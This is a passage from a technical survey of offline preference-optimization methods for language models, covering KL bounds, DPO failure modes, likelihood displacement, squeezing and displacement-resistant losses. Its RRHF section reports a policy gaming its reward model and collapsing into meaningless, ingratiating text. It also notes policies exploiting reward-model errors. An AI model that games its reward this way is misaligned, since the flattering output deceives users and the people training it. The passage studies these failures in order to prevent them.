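which is 0.81 nats for n = 5, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

To see where the formula comes from, line up all possible responses to a prompt from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its probability under the starting model. Sampling a response is then the same as picking a random point, and the best of n samples is the response at the highest of n random points. The highest point lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from a single random point is

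∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Converting points back to responses merges all the points in each stretch into one response, and merging outcomes cannot raise a KL divergence. The density never exceeds n, so no response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model, and a response that the starting model would never write still has zero probability.

Beirami and colleagues assume that the n samples are independent draws from the starting model, no two responses have the same reward, and the number of possible responses is finite. Stiennon and colleagues and Gao, Schulman and Hilton, among others, had earlier treated the formula as exact. The formula can greatly overestimate the KL when a few responses have most of the probability. With two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing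 with n. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so the formula is usually close for long answers, where that probability tends to be tiny.

The bound applies to the distribution the model is trained to imitate, but the trained model can differ from that distribution. If training repeats one stored winner until the model writes nothing else, and that winner has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 each under the starting model, the trained model is 300 nats from its starting distribution on that prompt.

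Weighting the stored responses is a finer version of the same idea. In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a fixed reference model attempt maths problems, with up to five tries at each, and weighted every attempt in proportion to exp(R/β), where R is higher for quicker success. The loss for supervised training with these weights has no KL term, but its target is π_ref · exp(R/β) / Z, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. The match is approximate in practice, partly because they train only on the last answer of each attempt. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the method averaged 60.5% across six benchmarks, compared with 60.2% for an online method that generated new attempts throughout training. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only strengthen useful behaviour that already appears in the stored attempts.

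### Pushing rejected responses down

No bound of this kind applies to DPO and similar losses, which also lower the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses: the stored preferred one, the stored rejected one, and one that is not in the pool.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO margin | KL from reference (nats) |
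|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.95 | 0.25 |
| Policy B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.95 | 1.25 |

Both policies make the preferred response seven times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss at every β. Their IPO losses are also equal, as are their SimPO losses if the two stored responses have the same length. But policy B writes the preferred response much less often than the reference model did, and writes the unseen response 92% of the time. The loss −log π(w), which trains a model to imitate the preferred response, is much lower for policy A (0.36) than for policy B (2.66).

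Policy B's KL is fairly low only because the unseen response was already common under the reference model. If the reference model gave that response a probability of one in a million and split the rest evenly between the other two, policy B would have a KL of 12.5 nats and the same DPO loss as before. The loss allows both policies, and which one training approaches depends on how its updates move probability to unseen responses.

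### What the stored data must cover

Song and colleagues turned this problem into a general result. They assume that the stored responses come from the starting model, and their analysis depends on a condition called global coverage. It requires a finite constant C such that, for every policy π, every prompt and every response,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

The condition applies to every policy, including, for any given response, one that always writes it. The starting model must therefore give each possible response a probability of at least 1/C.

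Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, using an example with only three responses, of which the starting model can write two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of each of those two by a small amount e. A DPO reward is β times a log-ratio, so each of the two responses ends up at exp(−e/β) times its ideal probability. The ideal probabilities add up to one, so the missing share, 1 − exp(−e/β), goes to the third response. Because the starting model never writes that response, the KL divergence from the starting model is infinite. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 moves 9.5% of the probability to the third response, and an error of 0.1 moves 63%. They prove a similar result for IPO and conjecture that it holds for other contrastive offline methods.

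Another of their constructions avoids the unrealistic probability of zero. All responses are equally good, and one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the starting model. If DPO overestimates that response's reward by 10 and gets all the others right, the mean squared error over the starting model's samples is only 0.01. But at β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the response's probability by exp(100) before normalizing, so it generates almost nothing else. The reverse KL is then 9.2 nats and the forward KL is about 91 nats.

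Assuming global coverage, Song and colleagues prove that the trained policy's score on the KL-penalized objective is within a constant times C·√ε of the best possible score, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's samples. This guarantee is nearly meaningless for language models because C is so large. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token requires a C of at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and most strings are far less likely than that response, so they require an even larger C.

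These worst-case results show that policies far from the starting model can fit the stored data nearly perfectly, but they don't show that training produces such policies. Fixed data alone therefore don't guarantee that a contrastive method stays close to the starting model.

The classical online objective has a stronger guarantee because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If a reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β. This bound holds even if the stored comparisons cover little of the response space.

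### Adding a penalty on fresh samples

Song and colleagues used this difference to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated on responses that the policy generates during training. Nobody has to judge these new responses, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

They trained two Pythia models on the Reddit summarization data for one epoch, with three random seeds each. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

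| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty cut the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and both wrote better summaries. In a separate five-epoch run, HyPO also kept the 2.8B model closer to its starting point than DPO did.

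The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, about four times the rate that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in the experiment described earlier. DPO moved this far in one pass over a fixed pool, even with a reference model in its loss. Since HyPO used the same stored pairs and the same DPO loss, its lower KL is good evidence that the pool failed to prevent a large part of the drift.

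Song and colleagues also tested HyPO on chat, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. They added a length penalty in this experiment and did not report KL, so the gain may not come from reduced drift. The fresh samples also increased the training time for one epoch from 3 hours to 18.

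### Replacing the pool during training

The most direct way to test whether a fixed pool of responses limits how far the model can move is to keep the loss the same and sample new responses from the policy during training. Yuan and colleagues did this with RRHF.

For each prompt, RRHF collects several responses, which can come from the starting model, other models or people. A reward model or human judges rank them. The ranking loss drops to zero once the policy orders the responses correctly, so it doesn't keep pushing the worse ones down as DPO does. After that, only the supervised term is left, and it trains the model to imitate the best response in the pool.

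In the main experiments, each prompt had four responses from the starting model and two from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset. The table shows results for Alpaca 7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. Perplexity measures how unlikely the new model's text is under GPT-2, an older language model. Very high values usually indicate unnatural text.

| Training | Average reward | Perplexity |
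|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.18 | 14.3 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.8 |
| RRHF, fixed pool | −1.03 | 14.8 |
| RRHF, new responses every 32 steps | 0.34 | 63.8 |
| RRHF, new responses every 32 steps, with KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.8 |

With the fixed pool, RRHF matched PPO's reward, and its perplexity barely changed. When the policy generated new responses and updated its sampler every 32 steps, the reward rose sharply and the text became friendly but meaningless, consisting largely of thanks and offers of further help. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented most of this, and the model still reached a higher reward than with the fixed pool.

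The fixed pool also seems to have capped the reward. In all ten of Yuan and colleagues' settings with a single fixed pool, the trained model's average reward was within 0.08 of the average reward of the best stored responses. They conclude that RRHF learns to imitate best-of-n sampling. A model that exactly imitated the best of four independent samples from the starting model would have a KL of at most 0.64 nats, but this bound doesn't apply to these runs because the pool included responses from the dataset and the team generated the others with beam search, which looks for high-probability text rather than drawing independent samples.

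Small steps are unlikely to explain Alpaca's stability with the fixed pool. The team trained for three epochs at a peak learning rate of 0.00002, at least twenty times the rates in Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison. The supervised term may have helped, but the runs with new responses used it too, and changing the pool was enough to make them collapse.

But a fixed pool did not always prevent damage. When the team started from the original LLaMA 7B, which has had no instruction tuning, one fixed pool raised perplexity from 20.8 to 67.1, while another, built with a different version of beam search, lowered it to 17.0. The team didn't measure KL in any of these runs, and perplexity under GPT-2 would not detect drift toward fluent but unusual answers.

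### SimPO's objective in online training

Çağatan and Akgün asked a similar question about SimPO. They took the entropy objective behind its loss and optimized it online, with the policy generating its own summaries of Reddit posts and a learned reward model r scoring them. For a response of n tokens, the policy received

r(x, y) − (β/n) · log π(y|x),

so responses that were less likely under the policy earned a larger bonus. They tried six values of β between 0.01 and 0.5 on three sizes of Pythia model, and compared these runs with online training that used an ordinary KL penalty.

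| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | over-optimized | over-optimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | stable |
| Pythia 6.9B | over-optimized | stable at 10⁻⁷ | stable |

With the entropy bonus, the 2.8B model over-optimized in every setting and never beat its starting model, even when the limit on the size of each policy update was 2,000 times tighter than the default. The bonus wasn't responsible for the stability of the stable 1B runs, because the model did about as well without it.

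Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to how the two terms respond to drift. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows when the policy's own responses become less likely, so it can reward further movement. As a check, they reversed the sign of the entropy term. The reversal stabilized the 1B model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but gave no stable improvement at 2.8B.

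The researchers infer that SimPO works offline because the stored data and the target margin provide a restraint that online training lacks. The experiment can't establish this, because the online runs use a learned reward model as well as fresh responses. The reward model may have errors that the policy can exploit, whereas SimPO learns directly from recorded comparisons. The collapse in the online runs could come from the fresh responses, the reward model's errors, or both.

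Yuan and colleagues' RRHF experiment partly avoids this confound, since the same reward model ranked responses in both the fixed-pool and resampled runs. With a fixed pool, though, the reward model's mistakes could only change the order of six stored responses per prompt. Resampling let the policy find and reinforce any response that the reward model overrated. A fixed pool may therefore work mainly by limiting the harm an imperfect reward model can do, a protection separate from any limit on KL.

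Çağatan and Akgün's own offline runs also weaken their explanation. They trained Pythia 1B with SimPO on stored summary pairs, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ it over-optimized at every target margin they tried, including zero. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ it did well. The 1B model behaved much the same offline and online, failing at the higher rate and remaining stable at a lower one. The evidence for a difference between offline and online training comes mostly from the 2.8B model, but the offline SimPO runs used only the 1B model. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance could partly explain why the middle-sized model was the least stable.

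### Who wrote the stored responses

The best-of-n bound limits the distance from the model that wrote the pool. If the starting model wrote it, the target for imitating the best of 16 responses is within 1.84 nats of the starting model. If another model wrote the pool, the bound does not limit the distance from the starting model. For example, if a stronger model's 300-token answers have a log-probability that is on average 0.3 nats per token higher under that model than under the starting model, a policy that imitates them perfectly will be 90 nats from where it started, even with one response per prompt and so no selection.

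The RRHF experiments show this effect. In one set of runs, Yuan and colleagues trained three different starting models on only the two responses the dataset provides for each prompt.

| Starting model | Reward before | Reward after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.31 | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.31 | 14.3 | 18.9 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses | −1.46 | −1.31 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

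The three models ended up with the same reward and almost the same perplexity, although they had started far apart. Alpaca, the best of the three at the start, ended with a lower reward than it had before training. When Alpaca instead trained only on its own samples, its reward rose to −1.08 and its perplexity stayed close to the original, at 13.7. These are only two summary measures, but they suggest that a fixed pool holds a model near whichever model wrote the responses, and so keeps it near its starting point only if the starting model wrote them.

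Many popular datasets don't meet this condition. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a range of models, including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also undermines the theory behind some methods designed to prevent over-optimization. One of these methods, χ²PO, modifies DPO to penalize large probability ratios more strongly, and another adds a supervised term. Their guarantees require the stored responses to come from the starting model, or from a distribution that the researcher otherwise knows or can approximate, but users of UltraFeedback can't calculate the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers.

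The guarantees of these methods are valuable because they need much less coverage than DPO's. For a single policy π, Barla and colleagues measure coverage by the sum of π(y)² / π_data(y) over all responses, averaged over prompts, where π_data is the distribution that produced the pool. A low value means the pool contains plenty of what that policy would write. DPO's guarantee depends on the highest value for any policy. If a pool consists almost entirely of two equally common responses, with a third appearing once in a million samples, then a policy that writes the first two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a value of 1.64. The policy that always writes the third has the highest value, one million.

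PEPO needs the pool to cover only a single policy, and it can be used without knowing who wrote the responses. It trains several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favours responses to which all of them give a reasonable probability. If only one model has moved probability to an unseen response, the low probabilities from the others keep PEPO from favouring it. The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate case, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so the bound is too large to be useful for a language model.

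On UltraFeedback, with each method taken at its best epoch, PEPO beat its starting model in 76.1% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 87.2% for Mistral 7B. χ²PO won 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with a supervised term won 69.7% and 72.4%. Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the pool and the starting model. They tested this in a synthetic experiment where the starting policy generated the data, but they did not test the language models on a pool written by the starting model. PEPO's lead in the language model comparison could also come from combining several models.

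## Where does probability go when preferred responses become less likely?

In the earlier example of two policies with equal DPO loss, the probability of the preferred response under policy B fell from 0.40 to 0.07. Preferred responses often become less likely in real training runs too. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports one such run, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs of dialogue responses for 1,000 epochs, far longer than usual. The table gives average log-probabilities in nats.

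| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. That gap widened by 117 nats even though the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 61. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

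Probabilities add up to one, so other responses must gain whatever the stored pair loses. The stored response loses a negligible amount, since a log-probability of −247 means a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. But a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so an update that lowers the token probabilities of one response also changes those of countless others, and this sharing determines what the model writes instead.

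### One prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multi-token responses, interactions between training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it without any of these factors. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model replied with a single token of agreement or disagreement. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

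| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

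They saw similar results without the supervised stage, and with IPO in place of DPO, so IPO's finite target margin doesn't prevent displacement.

If every token's score were a free parameter, this couldn't happen. The update would raise the preferred token's score and lower the rejected token's by the same amount, and the preferred token would always become more likely. In a real model, a token's score is the inner product of that token's own vector and a hidden vector representing the text so far. All tokens share the hidden vector. Write W_v for the vector of token v. Training moves the hidden vector in the direction W_w − W_l, which changes the score of every token v in proportion to

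W_v · (W_w − W_l).

Tokens gain the most probability when their vectors point along the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, that difference may have little to do with what the preferred token means.

Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in only one coordinate, which runs from denial to agreement. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" then gives a vector that points towards agreement. Moving the hidden vector two units in that direction multiplies the weight of "Never" by e⁻⁴, "No" by e⁻² and "Yes" by e² before normalization.

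| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to 126, so the loss has fallen, but the model now usually answers "Yes". The example holds the token vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues' analysis lets them change too, but makes a different simplification by treating each hidden vector as directly trainable.

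### Pairs that are too similar

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden vectors along the way. Let S(y) be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of response y. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, of a pair as

CHES = S(w) · S(l) − ‖S(w)‖².

Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that the preferred response's probability will fall more for pairs with a higher score. The score also reflects response length. If all the hidden vectors were the same unit vector, the score would equal n_w · (n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, so pairs with a longer rejected response would score higher. Razin and colleagues noticed this tendency in UltraFeedback, where over 99% of the inner products are positive for Llama 3 8B.

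"Unintentional Unalignment" tested whether CHES predicts how far the probability of preferred responses falls. It ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. The probability of preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subset. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the similarity of the final hidden vectors, didn't predict the fall.

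The score predicts how far preferred responses will fall, but not what will replace them. Razin and colleagues therefore turned to a task where good and bad replacements are easy to tell apart. They had the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a set from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They preferred refusals to compliance and used a reward model to choose when both responses refused or both complied. Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals.

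Training on these pairs made the models refuse less often, even though the only aim was to teach refusal and the data included no helpfulness examples. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The rates fell even though the starting models had written the response pools themselves.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter still worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs. The filter favoured pairs with one refusal and one compliant response, so in this task selecting pairs by those labels might work nearly as well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that discarding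 similar pairs may lose useful information, even if a margin-based loss extracts it poorly.

### The squeezing effect

Similarity isn't the only cause. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens when training pushes down a token that was already unlikely. With a step of size c, the score of the token under pressure changes by −c(1 − p), where p is its current probability. The score of every other token i rises by c · p_i, so the likeliest tokens gain the most. Take four possible next tokens and c = 1:

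| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One push down on A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| One push down on D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Three pushes down on D | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Pushing down the likely token A raises the probability of all the others. Pushing down the unlikely token D raises only A's probability, by 0.10. D had only 0.01 to lose, so the rest comes from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely token other than the one being pushed down always gains probability, and show that when that token already holds most of the probability, all the others lose some.

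Ren and Sutherland's proof covers only the downward push. Where the preferred and rejected responses share the preceding text, the upward push on the preferred token cancels the c · p_i terms. The effect therefore matters mainly after the two responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland leave the full interaction between the two pushes to later work.

To test where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models, using 5,000 pairs each from Anthropic's dialogue data and UltraFeedback. They tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. All of these became less likely, after a brief rise in the preferred responses. At each position in the preferred response, they also measured the log-probability of the token the model ranked first. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The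 top-ranked tokens reflect the starting model's tendencies and don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing concentration of probability on these tokens explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO runs.

Reverse KL can stay small despite squeezing, as it does in the earlier case of a policy that drops all but one response. If all the probability in the token example moved to A, the reverse KL would be only 0.36 nats, but the average log-ratio on preferred responses would change greatly.

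Ren and Sutherland propose running supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, this made the model slightly worse before DPO, when it won 47% of comparisons against a model trained the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude judged, and the probability of other responses fell more slowly. This is good evidence that squeezing does harm, because the two DPO stages differed only in their starting model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also take images, likewise traces the problem to rejected responses to which the model already gives low probability. DPO's own weighting often doesn't reduce the push on these responses enough.

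By this account, responses sampled from the model itself should cause less squeezing, since they are already fairly likely. But Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs came from the models themselves and still caused harmful displacement. Sampling from the starting model may reduce squeezing, but it also tends to produce pairs of similar responses.

### A bag-of-words model

In a simple enough model, it is possible to follow displacement exactly. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a bag-of-words policy, which draws every token independently from one distribution and ignores word order. Each vocabulary token has a score, and all scores start at zero. For a pair of n-token responses, let c(y) count how often each token occurs in response y, and let Δ = c(w) − c(l). Every DPO step moves the scores along Δ, so at any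 point they equal τ · Δ, where τ grows with training. The log-probability of the preferred response is then at most

τ · [ c(w) · Δ − n · max Δ ].

The product c(w) · Δ is the sum of Δ's entries for the n tokens of the preferred response, so it can't exceed n times the largest entry. The bracket is therefore zero or negative, so this upper bound falls or stays level as training continues. Probability moves towards a response that repeats the token with the largest entry in Δ.

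For example, let the vocabulary be "yes", "no", "thank" and "you", and train the policy to prefer "yes thank you" to "no thank you".

| τ | "yes thank you" | Upper bound | "no thank you" | "yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |

Fisch and colleagues' result concerns the bound, whereas the preferred response's actual probability in this example rises at first and begins to fall only after τ reaches about 0.7, so stopping early can prevent its decline. But by τ = 1 the repetitive response is already ten times as likely as at the start, so a gain in the preferred response's probability doesn't mean the policy is working well.

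Fisch and colleagues point out another limit of early stopping. The preferred response degrades faster when the two responses in a pair are similar, but real datasets mix similar and distinct pairs, and a single stopping time applies to all of them. Stopping soon enough to protect the similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on the distinct ones. A real language model uses context and can learn not to repeat itself, so the example shows the direction of the pressure but not its likely size.

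### When a decline is harmless

Some researchers consider a decline in the probability of preferred responses normal. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, averaged over the reference model's own samples, equals minus the forward KL, so it is never positive. If supervised fine-tuning has made the preferred responses resemble those samples, any change to the policy should lower their average log-probability, even if the policy improves. In the first section's three-response example with β = 1, the probability of the best response rises from 0.50 to 0.73, yet the average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is −0.12.

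Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, attribute the decline in the probability of preferred responses to the choice of reference model. They found little trend without prior fine-tuning on those responses. Ren and Sutherland also saw a faster decline after longer supervised fine-tuning, but they explain it by squeezing, because longer fine-tuning concentrates the model's probability and makes rejected responses less likely. Both explanations predict the same curve for the preferred responses, so measuring that curve can't show which explanation is right.

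The forward KL argument covers fresh samples from the reference model, so it doesn't support the stronger conclusion, described in the survey passage in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of preferred responses. Training can raise the likelihood of the specific responses in its dataset, as it did for Razin and colleagues' low-CHES pairs. They also found displacement in models that had skipped the supervised stage, so preferred responses don't have to resemble the reference model's samples to become less likely.

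A decline in the preferred response's probability can also be useful, because that response may be only the better of two mediocre answers and the probability may move to a better unseen one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair raised the likelihood of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one and barely changed the likelihood of an unrelated one. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, since DPO regularly improves benchmark results there.

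When preferred responses lose probability, the displacement is benign if the responses that gain it are as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A prompt with many good answers leaves more room for benign displacement than a maths problem with one correct result. The outcome also depends on the preference pair, because a refusal paired with a harmful answer teaches the model the difference that matters, while two refusals differ mainly in wording. When squeezing shifts probability to the starting model's most likely continuation, the outcome depends on how good that continuation is. A developer has to sample from the trained policy and judge the responses to tell which kind of displacement occurred.

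### Losses that resist displacement

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, looked for the source of displacement in the KL penalty behind DPO. Write t for π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which a response's probability has changed. A more general penalty averages some function f(t) over the reference model's responses, and f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. The corresponding loss is

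−log σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) ),

where f′ is the derivative of f. The derivation works, under mild smoothness conditions, if f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero.

Pipano and colleagues show that the same loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the stored responses. If f has its minimum at c ≤ 1 and some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those of the stored responses, the solution gives each stored response at most c times its reference probability. For t log t, the minimum is at 1/e, so even the preferred response keeps at most 37% of its original probability. To avoid this drop, f must have its minimum at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The result applies to ideal solutions and doesn't describe how probabilities change during training.

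SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at 1. This changes the DPO score from β log t to β(log t)/t. If a response's probability halves, its effective β doubles, so the loss increasingly penalizes further falls in the preferred response's probability. The table compares SquaredPO with DPO and χPO, whose f has its minimum at about 0.57. Each method was used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries, and the table shows win rates against the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge.

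| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO.

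SquaredPO was stable but barely improved on the starting model. Part of that stability may come from a stronger restraint on the rejected response, because all three methods used settings typical for DPO, including β = 0.01. At that value, if only the rejected response's log-probability changes and it falls by 6 nats, SquaredPO's scaled margin is about 24, where the loss is almost zero. DPO's scaled margin after the same fall is 0.06, so training continues at nearly full strength. A comparison with DPO at a larger β would help separate the effect of a better-shaped penalty from that of less movement overall.

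Other methods treat preferred and rejected responses differently or change the optimizer. *ACPO* (2026) places an asymmetric constraint on the loss for models that take images and text. In its DPO run, the implicit reward of the preferred response rose and then fell back to about +2, while that of the rejected response reached −25. The constraint kept the preferred reward higher while preserving the margin. Implicit reward is normally β times the log-ratio, so a final value of +2 would mean that the preferred responses were still more likely than at the start, and this decline doesn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition of displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the DPO loss but dampens updates along directions of high curvature, where its analysis finds that lowering the probability of rejected responses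 makes errors grow fastest.

Preventing displacement doesn't reliably produce a better model. After one epoch, SquaredPO had a length-corrected score of 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.6% for DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

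## Does a supervised loss on the preferred response hold the model in place?

Developers often guard against displacement by adding a second term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response. For one pair, the combined loss is

−log σ(βm) − (λ/n) · log π(w),

where m is the DPO margin, n is the number of tokens in the preferred response w, and λ is the weight of the supervised term. Some versions leave out the division by n.

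The supervised term pulls the policy towards the stored preferred responses, whoever wrote them, and doesn't contain the reference model. Without the division by n, its average over the data is λ · KL(p_w ‖ π) plus a constant, where p_w is the distribution of those responses. If the starting model wrote both responses in each pair and the judge always picked the one with the higher reward, p_w is the best-of-2 distribution, which is at most 0.19 nats from the starting model. If a stronger model wrote the responses, p_w can be 90 nats away, as in the earlier example of 300-token answers, and the term then adds to drift.

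*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the term does to the solution. This is a different team from Liu, Liu and Cohan, who studied reference models. In the example, a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | True reward | KL from reference (nats) |
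|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The DPO optimum closest to the reference | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Optimum with the supervised term | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Any policy that never writes the second response minimizes the DPO loss. Of these policies, the supervised term selects the one that always writes the first response. That policy has the highest reward but isn't the closest to the reference model. The term improves quality here because the stored preferred response is the best one. If the only comparison had been between the second and third responses, the same term would have moved all the probability to the second, lowering the true reward from its starting value to 0.5.

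### How strong the pull is

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives a β of 0.1 and a supervised weight of 0.2. For a preferred response of 200 tokens, the supervised term pushes up log π(w) with a constant gradient of 0.2/200 = 0.001. The preference term also pushes it up, with a gradient of βσ(−βm), which starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin m grows.

If both terms push log π(w) up, its fall must come from the downward push on the rejected response, which acts on the same parameters. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l) with respect to those parameters. A small step of gradient descent on this one pair raises log π(w) only if

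g_w · g_l / ‖g_w‖² < 1 + (λ/n) / ( βσ(−βm) ).

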